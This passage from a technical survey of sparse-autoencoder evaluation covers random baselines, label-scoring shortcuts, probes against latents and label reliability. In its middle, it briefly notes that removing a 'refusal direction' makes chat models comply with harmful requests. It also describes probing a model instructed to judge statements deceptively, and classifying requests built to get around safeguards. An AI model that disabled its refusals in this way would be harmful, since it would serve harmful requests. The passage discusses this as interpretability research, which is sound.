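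Korznikov and colleagues followed one SAE through training. After 5 per cent of the steps, its explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with a final value of 0.86, while most of its directions had hardly moved. They suspect that partly random dictionaries work because the encoder learns to pick useful combinations from a large random set, but they do not claim to have confirmed this.

Other simple baselines also reconstruct surprisingly well. *stefanhex s shortform* reports that K-means clustering, which replaces each activation with the centre of its nearest cluster, explained 72 to 87 per cent of the variance in one language model's activations. This amounts to a dictionary with a single active latent. Agreement between SAEs trained with different random seeds also needs a baseline. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that reconstruction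 can appear to have settled while the similarity between two SAEs' directions is still within 1.5 per cent of the level for two random dictionaries. Longer training increased the agreement, so some disagreement between seeds only means that training stopped too early.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs. They advise anyone proposing a new type of SAE to train all three baselines on the same data and report the gap for each measure separately. For the citation latent, a good label score would not rule out a fault in the dictionary, because the score does not depend on the latent's direction.

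### Rules that ignore the label, and labels from other latents

A random network or dictionary requires new training, but a label is easy to randomise. One can give the scorer a label that belongs to another latent, or replace the scorer with a rule that does not use the label. Chen did both. Chen's rule counts marked tokens and reached 0.969, while language models that were given the labels reached 0.838. The rule succeeds because of how Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE latents with their labels and scores, built its fuzzing tests.

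In a snippet where the latent is active, the code marked only the tokens with at least 30 per cent of the snippet's highest strength. In an inactive snippet, it marked random tokens, and their number matched the average number of active tokens in an active snippet, including weakly active ones. Suppose the citation latent typically activates on three tokens of a citation, with strengths of 10, 2 and 1. Active snippets then get one mark, while inactive ones get three. Anyone who noticed this difference could answer every question correctly without knowing that the latent is related to law.

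Chen derives a limit on how well such rules can do. If $a_k$ is the share of active snippets with *k* marks and $b_k$ the share of inactive ones, no rule that only counts marks can have a balanced accuracy above

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} \sum_k \lvert a_k - b_k \rvert$$

If every inactive snippet has three marks, and 94 per cent of active snippets have one mark and the other 6 per cent have three, the limit is 0.97. If active and inactive snippets have the same distribution of marks, the limit is 0.5.

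A rule can accept any snippet with fewer marks than the largest number in the test, which does not require knowing how many marks the inactive snippets had. On 500 new latents, this version scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On 27 tests of latents from Gemma-2-2B, the difference was too uncertain to tell which scored higher.

None of this shows that the language models were counting marks. Chen checked by giving inactive snippets the same distribution of marks as active ones. The counting rule fell to 0.499, but the score of a Llama model that had produced many of the original results changed by only 0.001. Its score had been honest all along, though nobody could have known that from the original test. Another scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did seem to use a different clue. It accepted active snippets 24 percentage points less often when the token in the middle was unmarked.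 (Those snippets may also have been harder to judge, but the Llama model had little extra trouble with them.)

Chen proposes a rule for when a score is evidence about a label. Let *B* be the best score of a chosen set of rules that never read the label, applied to the same snippets. The score *S* of a label ℓ counts as evidence only if

$$S(\ell) > B \quad \text{and} \quad S(\ell') \le B$$

where ℓ′ is a label taken from another latent. The first condition rules out scores that the construction of the test could explain. The second rules out scores that the scorer could get from the text alone, for example by guessing that unusual words are more likely to activate a latent.

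To see whether any scorer could meet this standard, Chen built a cleaner test from ordinary web text for 49 latents of GPT-2 small. Each latent had about ten passages, half chosen at random and half containing a token that activated it, at a random position. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. It predicted the latent's strength on every token, a task called simulation. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true strengths when it was given the right labels, and 0.013 when it was given labels from other latents. Rules based on position scored at most 0.015. An open model with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern with a smaller gap, scoring 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with labels from other latents.

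The same scorer fails the first condition on Neuronpedia's own snippets, even though it scores higher there, at 0.478. Most of those snippets place the latent's strongest token exactly in the middle, so a rule that always predicts activity on the middle token scores about 0.72. Chen also trained a small network on such snippets without labels, and it reached 83 per cent of the score of an identical network that was given labels.

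OpenAI's tests from 2023 have a related weakness, because they mix the passages that activate a neuron most with random ones. On 400 neurons, GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of 0.160 with the true activity. A prediction that gave every token in a passage that passage's true average activity reached 0.288. It is valuable for a label to identify the right passages, but a score that combines passages and tokens cannot show whether it also identifies the right tokens. Chen recommends reporting the correlation within passages separately.

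Passing the shuffled-label test is only a minimum requirement, because a label from another latent is usually completely wrong and labelling faults are often subtler. On a latent for all legal citations, the label "Citations of U.S. Supreme Court decisions" is too narrow, but it would easily outscore a label about cookery. Passing the test therefore shows that the score depends on the label, but not that the label has the right scope.

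Chen notes that the shortcuts may not affect published comparisons, because cues that raise every latent's score by a similar amount would leave their order unchanged. Across the 49 latents, Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's snippets and on the web text had a rank correlation of 0.73, and a test planned in advance did not show that the cues had changed the order. But the test also detected no change when Chen planted a cue, probably because the planted cue raised the scores without reordering the latents much. It is therefore unclear how well the test could detect a real change in order.

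Chen could rescore only one published difference between dictionaries, in which an SAE for Gemma-2-9B with about 131,000 latents scored 0.03 higher than one with 16,000. Removing the cue from the marks changed the gap by 0.004, so the cue does not explain the published result. However, with the scorer used in this test, the smaller dictionary scored slightly higher with or without the cue, by a margin that could be due to chance.

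## Supervised checks on the same network

Random controls show what a score depends on, but not whether a particular network represents legal citations. A more direct test is to compare a linear probe with the best latents, as in the board-game experiments, on passages with and without citations.

The latents for this comparison usually come from a simple ranking, which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, describe. For each latent *i*, they compare its average strength on the set $T_1$ of passages with the concept and the set $T_0$ of passages without it:

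$$\Delta_i = \left|\, \frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{x \in T_1} f_i(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{x \in T_0} f_i(x) \right|$$

One check is to train a classifier on only the *k* latents with the largest difference. With *k* = 1, this tests whether a single latent carries the concept.

The final test needs new passages. With 100 passages of each kind and 16,384 latents unrelated to citations, the best latent could reach an AUROC of about 0.66 on the passages used to choose it, but would fall back to 0.5 on new ones. Even on new passages, some latents in a large dictionary will correlate with a concept by chance, as Korznikov and colleagues found with partly random SAEs, so the best latent from a random dictionary is a useful comparison.

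The choice of passages without citations matters just as much. Suppose half of them are ordinary prose and half are hockey scores. If the network confuses citations with hockey scores, neither the probe nor any latent can tell the two apart, and both score about 0.75. If the hockey scores are replaced with Bible verses, which the network separates from citations but the dictionary merges with them, the probe scores close to 1 and the merged latent still scores about 0.75. If the latent is fine and only its label is too narrow, both score close to 1. If the passages without citations were all ordinary prose, both would score close to 1 in all three cases.

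| Probe | Best latent | Best few latents | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The network and dictionary both have the concept, so a bad label score points to the labelling |
| High | Low | High | The dictionary splits the concept, or the concept combines several simpler ones |
| High | Low | Low | The dictionary omits the concept or spreads it over many latents |
| Low | Low | Low | The network lacks the concept, or a linear probe cannot read it |
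| Low | High | High | The probe had too few examples, or no linear rule separates the concept |

A probe on the SAE's reconstruction helps with the third row. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains separate probes on the original activations, the reconstruction, all the latent strengths, and the best five, two and one latents. If accuracy drops on the reconstruction, the SAE has discarded information about the concept. If it drops only when the probe is limited to a few latents, the information is still there but spread across more latents.

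### When a probe succeeds without the concept

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

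A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was 97.2 per cent accurate on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on random tags. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer was 97.3 per cent accurate on the real task and 92.8 per cent on the random one, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The hidden layer added almost nothing except capacity to memorise. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second, 97.2 against 96.6 per cent, but the second layer had higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0.

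However, random tags are not a neutral control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control, so the control rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a random task reveals only the probe's capacity. Activations that identify the word also determine its random tag, so a high control score may partly reflect how easily a probe can read the word's identity.

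Designing the control around a particular shortcut is often better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will help the model solve a task. Early states help more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states from the same position, which leaves position as the only useful clue. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another. For the citation probe, one could shuffle the labels separately among passages that contain the word "court" and passages that do not, then measure how far the real probe outperforms one trained on the shuffled labels.

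A probe can read the right concept even if the network does not use it. Testing whether the network uses the concept requires an intervention, such as removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the output changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, note that according to earlier work of this kind, a probe's accuracy need not match how important the information is to the task. They add that a good intervention must remove all of the concept and nothing else.

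Their own experiment used a probe for truthfulness on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had instructions to judge factual statements deceptively. They ranked SAE latents by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each latent. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings. They then subtracted chosen latents from the activations:

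$$\tilde{x} = x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Removing latents that ranked highly on both lists changed between 13 and 27 per cent of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing latents that only matched the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random ones changed 1 per cent. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference was smaller, at 12.2 per cent against 8.5. The experiment removes latents rather than the probe's direction, so a faulty dictionary could distort the result.

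If the network carries information about citations but never uses it, a missing citation latent is still a dictionary fault for a lawyer who wants to find citations, but it matters little to someone who wants to explain the network's output.

### When a linear probe fails

A probe can fail because the experimenter chose the wrong layer, the wrong token or too few examples, or because they probed for the wrong concept, as with disc colour in Othello. A linear probe can also fail without any of these mistakes, even when the concept has its own direction.

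Suppose a network represents Bible verses by the direction (1, 0), hockey scores by (0, 1) and legal citations by (1, 1), and that only one is present at a time. A citation of strength 1 gives the activations (1, 1). A Bible verse of strength 2 gives (2, 0) and a hockey score of strength 2 gives (0, 2). The point (1, 1) is halfway between these two, so any linear probe gives the citation the average of the scores it gives the other two. That average cannot be higher than both scores, so no linear probe can accept the citation and reject the others. An SAE with a latent for each direction and a limit of one active latent would classify all three correctly.

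Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, describe this as the difference between a concept that is linearly represented and one that is linearly accessible. They estimate that when 100 of a million possible concepts are present at once, recovering them takes about 920 dimensions with a suitable nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. These estimates leave out constant factors, but many language models have activations with a few thousand dimensions, which is between the two figures.

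In their synthetic tests, the probe had to recognise a concept in combinations that had not occurred in training. A method that was given the true directions and optimised the strengths for each input was about 97 per cent accurate. With up to 500 concepts, a version that learned the directions reached 92 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe. Ordinary SAEs did not consistently outperform the probe, because they learned the wrong directions.

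Tests on real activations have found much less evidence of concepts that linear probes miss. Across eight text-classification tasks on Gemma-2-2B, the method with learned directions averaged 95.8 per cent, the linear probe 95.6 and a TopK SAE 94.6. These tasks did not include new combinations of concepts, where Barin-Pacela and colleagues expect linear probes to do worst. One could try a nonlinear probe when a linear one fails, but Hewitt and Liang's results show why its success would need to be checked against a control task.

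### Concepts that the dictionary left out

A network's behaviour sometimes shows that it has a concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary.

In searches of this kind, the researchers took the five latents most active on the last token of a short prompt for each concept, had Claude label them, and asked a person whether any label specifically identified the concept. A borough would count as missing if its latent was only the sixth most active or had a bad label. Some of the missing 40 per cent could therefore be labelling faults. The network's ability to list the boroughs also does not prove that it represents each one at the layer and token the researchers examined.

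Another analysis makes it more plausible that the dictionary omitted a concept. Templeton and colleagues looked for latents for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and compared the results with how often the words occurred in text. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents that ever became active. The largest dictionary had about 12 million such latents. By this rule, a dictionary would need roughly a billion of these latents to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The reconstruction can still contain a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

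If rarity in the training text is the cause, changing the text should help. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested this on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones. Earlier work had shown that removing this direction makes such models comply with harmful requests, so they knew the network used it. They then trained two SAEs on the same layer, one with general text, mostly from the web, and the other with chatbot conversations. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens.

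It took more than 32 latents from the general SAE to approximate the refusal direction better than the best single latent from the chat-trained SAE did. That chat-trained latent activated most strongly at the ends of harmful requests, while the closest latent from the general SAE seemed to respond to any mention of harm, including words like "bomb". Removing the chat-trained latent's direction from the network prevented refusals more effectively than removing the general latent's direction, and slightly more effectively than removing the reference direction.

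The network was the same in both cases, so the poor result with general text was a dictionary fault. The training text mattered more than the version of the network. An SAE trained on the activations of the base model (the network before chat training) on chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on general text.

Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE for each condition, on one small model, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. Their reference direction may also not be the only one for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports several geometrically distinct directions related to refusal. Steering along any of them changes how often the model refuses, but the style of refusal depends on the direction. For example, the model may cite a policy or ask for clarification.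 A latent that matches the reference direction poorly might match one of the others.

The amount of relevant training text can also distort comparisons between dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns that one SAE design may appear better than another because its training text better covers the tested concepts.

### Harmful requests and the dispute over what probing tests

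In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes and SAEs on harmful intent in user requests, a concept of practical importance. They trained on about 4,000 prompts. Some had additions designed to get around the model's safeguards, and others contained harmful text in a harmless task, such as counting its words. The final test used different datasets and other ways of getting around the safeguards.

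A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the final test. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Around 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The DeepMind team offered several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts the network uses, in which case even a perfect dictionary would need many latents. The SAE may represent the relevant concepts badly or leave some out. It may also have good latents for misleading clues, so that restricting a probe to a few latents does not favour the right ones.

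Probes on the SAE's reconstruction provide some evidence that the SAE left something out. They lost less than 0.002 in AUROC on prompts like those in training, but 0.048 on the final test. These probes could use everything in the reconstruction, so the need for many latents does not explain the loss. But the loss is small, and a probe on the reconstruction might also have learned a misleading clue. The team found one such clue by inspecting latents. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which separated the two sets because only the harmless one contained questions. The team removed this difference before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe.

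Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disagreed with the team about what the experiment had tested. Marks thought it tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, not whether the dictionary was complete or its concepts clear-cut. Even if an SAE decomposed the activations perfectly, Marks would not expect a probe on a few latents to generalise much better than an ordinary probe. The DeepMind side conceded in reply that harmful intent might not be a true concept in the network, but argued that a *large* gap still implies that the SAE failed to find the right concepts, and that a tool should work on tasks people care about.

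Marks is right that the gap cannot measure completeness. A dictionary could have perfect latents for weapons, instructions and fiction without having one for harmful intent. The gap still shows a dictionary fault for someone who needs that distinction, because the activations encode it and no single latent does.

Kantamneni and colleagues found similar results across 113 classification tasks, from identifying basketball players by name to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they selected the method that performed best on validation data. This was an SAE probe in 14 tasks, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes also did not help on average when training data were scarce or unbalanced.

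The same study shows why success with a few latents needs checking. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", with a final test in another language. The eight chosen latents included one labelled as mentions of living rooms and one labelled as objects and materials for scientific experiments. A probe using only the most relevant latent scored 0.024 higher on the final test than one using all eight.

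Newer SAE designs have not closed the gap. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports clear gains for a new type on a standard probing benchmark, but only marginal gains on the 113 tasks. The pattern also occurs outside language. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that, in a network for analysing neutrino detections, a linear probe predicted errors in the particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the paper's tests for the same property.

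The probe should have some advantage because, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a reconstruction cannot contain more information than the activations it comes from. They argue that the negative results all concern concepts specified in advance, whereas SAEs are most useful for finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. A probe cannot test for those because it needs labelled examples.

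### Supervised dictionaries as an upper bound

A probe shows that a distinction can be read from a network's activations, but not that a sparse dictionary could use it to reconstruct them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested this by building such a dictionary from labels. They used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Anna". Earlier research had identified the parts of the network that solve this task and suggested three attributes to label: the repeated name, the other name, and the order in which the names first appear.

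For each value *v* of an attribute *a*, the dictionary contains the average activation on sentences with that value, minus the overall average:

$$u_{a=v} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid a = v] - \mathbb{E}[x]$$

Adding the three relevant vectors to the overall average approximates an activation well. To change the other name from Anna to Mary, one subtracts the vector for Anna and adds the vector for Mary. Makelov and colleagues compared the network's next word after such an edit with its next word after they inserted activations from a sentence that contained the new value. The two agreed more than 80 per cent of the time for every attribute and every part of the network they tested. These activations therefore had a sparse dictionary with readable units, and the network used the information in it.

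SAEs trained on sentences from this task did worse than the supervised dictionary. By changing up to six latents, Makelov and colleagues could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the other name. With SAEs trained on general web text, they often had to change 32 or more latents to see a noticeable effect, and these SAEs did no better than SAEs trained on the task with random, frozen directions. Since the supervised dictionary had worked on the same activations, these failures were dictionary faults. Better training might reduce them, because the researchers did not tune the SAEs exhaustively.

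The supervised dictionary also helped to explain one failure of the SAEs. In one part of the network, the activations contained both names and the output depended on both, but the SAEs learned clear latents only for the name that was not repeated. That name's vectors were slightly longer, so leaving it out would have added more reconstruction error than leaving out the repeated name. When Makelov and colleagues artificially shortened those vectors, the SAEs learned more latents for the repeated name, so the small difference in length had been enough to hide it.

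This approach needs labels for nearly everything relevant to the task, which is feasible for three attributes of a template sentence but not for ordinary text. Labels can also be used to train an SAE. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) compares TopK SAEs with SAEs that have an extra loss to align their latents with known concepts. Both reconstructed the activations well, but only the supervised SAEs' latents reliably distinguished inputs with a concept from inputs without it. Readable latents were therefore compatible with good reconstruction, but the TopK SAEs learned a different solution. As with a probe, some of the supervised latents' success could come from learning the labels, so they need the same controls.

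## Experiments that change one stage and hold the rest fixed

Instead of randomising a stage of the explanation, one can replace it with another version that should work equally well, such as an SAE trained with another random seed, a second explainer or new example images. If the explanation changes while everything else stays the same, it depends on that stage and not only on the network.

Suppose five SAEs trained on the same network differ only in their random seed, and four of them have a latent for legal citations. The network cannot be the reason the fifth lacks one. If none of the five has such a latent, the cause could be the network or something all five SAEs share.

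### Changing the dictionary's random seed

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to measure how much the seed matters. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. All received the same billion activations in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

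They then took one SAE and looked for each of its latents in the other 95. A latent counted as reappearing in another SAE if some latent there had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to its own. For a latent with direction $d_i$, the reappearance rate is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_j \cos\!\left(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. They called a latent stable if its rate was at least 0.95, which means 91 or more of the 95 SAEs, and unstable if it was at most 0.05, which means four or fewer. The average rate was about 0.75. Around 52 per cent of latents were stable and 10 per cent unstable, although another set of results in the paper, apparently for the same setting, gives 45 and 8 per cent.

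This rule lets several latents match the same latent. Forcing a one-to-one pairing gave nearly the same matches. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also uses a stricter test, which requires the best pairings by encoder weights and by decoder directions to agree and both cosines to exceed 0.7.

Stable latents were easier to label. A language model, Qwen3-32B, wrote a label for each latent and then used the label to judge which of 14 new passages would activate the latent. Labels for stable latents got a perfect score 4.5 times as often as labels for unstable ones. A perfect score is more informative here than a good average because, according to the paper, the latent should be active in 12 of the 14 passages, so a scorer that always answered yes would be right about 86 per cent of the time.

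The labels also differed. Among latents with a score above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the labels for unstable latents and 11 per cent of those for stable ones. A typical unstable latent responded to "Tor" at the start of words, while a typical stable one responded to the phrase "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 used the label alone to predict whether a latent was stable, with 88 per cent accuracy on 100 labels.

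Something other than instability may have made the labels worse. Unstable latents were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and rare latents give both the SAE and the explainer fewer examples. The unstable latents also mattered less to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to make up for the unstable ones' lower activity, and still found a smaller effect on reconstruction and next-word prediction.

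When the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents, those that reappear across seeds, fell sharply, even though labels could still score highly. Stability is therefore better evidence than a good label score that a latent reflects something the network learned.

### A faulty dictionary or several good ones

SAEs can disagree because training stopped short of the best dictionary or because several dictionaries are equally good. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that two SAEs with the same objective, one trained on all the data and the other on a fixed fraction of it, approach the same directions as the data grow. The proof assumes that training approaches the optimum and that every optimal dictionary has the same directions. If two such SAEs disagree, there was too little data or one of these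 assumptions fails, but the disagreement does not show which.

Their experiments changed only the amount of training data. When a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B was trained on 5 million tokens, only 2 per cent of its latents passed the stricter matching test against an SAE trained on 500 million. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent passed, and reconstruction was already close to the full-data level. Label scores sometimes fell as the data increased. Someone who judged the SAEs trained on less data by their reconstruction and label scores would not have noticed that most of their latents differed from those of the full-data SAE.

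More data does not remove all the disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for their main setting to 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent. They think the remaining instability often comes from several dictionaries describing the same region of activation space equally well.

They tested the idea on synthetic activations with 100 known concepts in 32 dimensions. Eighty concepts had directions spread over the whole space, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs found the 80 almost every time. Latents in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other SAEs and matched the true directions poorly, although the plane's location was somewhat consistent across SAEs. This is unsurprising because three latents whose directions surround the origin can reproduce every point in a plane with at most two active at a time, so good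 reconstruction does not require the true 20 directions.

These dictionaries were not all equally correct. The researchers partly recovered the 20 true directions by clustering what the SAEs had failed to reconstruct, so the activations did contain them. Putting these directions into the SAE and retraining its encoder did not improve reconstruction, so training on reconstruction does not favour them. But a dictionary without them is still faulty for a user who needs to tell the 20 concepts apart. By contrast, if two SAEs divide the circle of weekdays at different points, neither division is necessarily better.

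The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the plane example suggests. The unstable latents lay in a smaller space than the stable ones, and that space was similar from seed to seed. But its effective dimension was still about 59 to 65 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 80 per cent for stable latents. This restricts the latents much less than a plane would, and Gerasimov and colleagues say their results do not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

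The share of unstable latents also varied widely between settings. It was 22 per cent in an early layer of GPT-2 and 3 per cent in a late one, at most about 4 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, and 47 per cent in one large dictionary for Pythia-160M. In SAEs trained with an L1 penalty and with about the same number of active latents, only 0.3 per cent of latents were unstable, but these SAEs explained 83 per cent of the variance instead of 89. Their stability does not make them more accurate, because an L1 penalty favours absorption whatever the seed.

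To build a more reproducible dictionary, the team pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the result. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE, which shows that good reconstruction did not depend on the least reproducible latents. Its average label score was 0.85, compared with 0.82. The method requires training several SAEs.

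### Changing how the labels are made and scored

The same approach works for the labelling method. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (July 2026) kept the latents fixed and changed one part of the labelling method at a time. They used BatchTopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual language model Apertus-8B, with about 160 to 270 latents in each experiment.

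They made four kinds of change:

- **Corpus.** The passages came from the Pile (a mixed collection on which the SAEs had trained), general web text called C4, Wikipedia, or computer code from GitHub.
- **Draw.** In five separate draws, ten passages came at random from the 100 that activated the latent most.
- **Explainer.** Either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini wrote the label.
- **Wording.** Gemini Flash rewrote each label in three ways that should mean the same.

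Gemini Flash scored each version on simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. To measure purity, it rated how clearly each passage expresses the label. The purity score is high if the passages that express the label are also the ones that activate the latent most.

The main measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It compares how much latents differ from one another with how much the score of the same latent changes between conditions:

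$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Suppose that latents for legal citations, Bible verses and hockey scores score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in one draw and 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in another. Each latent's two scores differ by 0.2, which gives a within-latent variance of 0.02. The latents' averages are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, with a variance of 0.04. Because each average combines two scores, half of the within-latent variance, 0.01, remains in the variance of the averages, so the true variance between latents is about 0.03. The ICC is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.02), or 0.6.

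If the second draw instead gives the same three scores in reverse order (0.3 for citations, 0.5 for Bible verses and 0.7 for hockey scores), the average score in each draw is unchanged, but the ICC falls to −1 because the best latent in one draw is the worst in the other. The average can therefore stay stable even when the scores for individual latents are completely unreliable. The first example also shows that an equal drop in every latent's score lowers the ICC, even if their order stays the same.

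The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
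| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a label had little effect on simulation and detection scores, but changing the passages strongly affected every score. When latents were ranked by simulation score, the top ten from one draw of passages overlapped with the top ten from another about as much as two random selections would.

Fuzzing had a low ICC throughout, partly because its scores barely differed between latents. Average fuzzing scores were only slightly above the chance level of 0.5, and most latents were close to the average. When $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is that small, even a little noise makes the ICC low.

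Much of the noise in simulation came from the scoring, most likely from the passages used for it, as one latent shows. The explainer described this latent in nearly the same words in all five draws, as algebraic equations and variable assignments, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was always 0.65. A researcher who saw only the draw that scored −0.18 might have called a readable latent uninterpretable.

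If draws are independent, averaging over more of them helps. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average over *m* draws, where ρ is the ICC for one:

$$R_m = \frac{m\rho}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Detection on Pythia takes 14 draws to reach 0.75. Simulation has an ICC of about zero, so by the formula, no number of draws would be enough.

### How much each change contributes

Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much of the variance came from each kind of change, and compared it with the effect of using a different type of SAE (BatchTopK, Matryoshka or an ordinary one with an L1 penalty). The figures below are percentages, again with Pythia first. Some differ from those in the paper's main text, but these come with confidence intervals.

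| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38, 39 | 50, 47 | 5, 5 | 4, 5 | 2, 3 |
| Detection | 60, 46 | 20, 17 | 11, 9 | 8, 13 | 1, 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48, 29 | 11, 8 | 11, 6 | 29, 57 | 0, 0 |
| Purity | 24, 23 | 63, 62 | 7, 9 | 7, 5 | 0, 1 |

They conclude that labelling choices together affect scores more than the type of SAE does, so a difference between two papers' scores may not reflect any difference between their dictionaries. This warning is justified, but it is easy to read too much into the percentages. Each row adds up to about 100 but leaves out differences between latents, so 50 per cent for the draw is not half of all variation in scores. The shares also depend on the alternatives the researchers chose. Corpora as different as Wikipedia and computer code will produce a larger share than two similar collections would, and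 including a badly trained SAE would have increased the share for SAE type.

The average simulation score varied widely across the five draws, and in the same pattern on both networks. The scores were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. If each latent's passages had varied independently, averages over more than 150 latents would hardly have changed between draws, and the two networks would not have shown the same pattern. Something in each draw must have affected nearly all the latents together. For example, each draw might have used the same positions in every latent's list of 100 passages.

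This common shift probably explains much of the share of variance attributed to draws, but not all of the unreliability. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that removing the shift would raise the ICC for simulation on Pythia only from −0.02 to about 0.1. The result may also apply less to procedures that always use a latent's ten strongest passages. With those passages, the average simulation score on the Pile was 0.71, higher than in any of the draws.

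A change of corpus is harder to interpret than a change of draw. A citation latent might score well on court opinions and badly on computer code because the score is noisy, or because the latent responds to something else in code. One latent in Apertus received the label "titles and headings" when the corpus was the Pile, a label about passive constructions when it was Wikipedia, and one about assembly language when it was GitHub. The explainer may have produced an unfounded label each time, but the latent may also mix several concepts, which would be a fault of the dictionary or the network.

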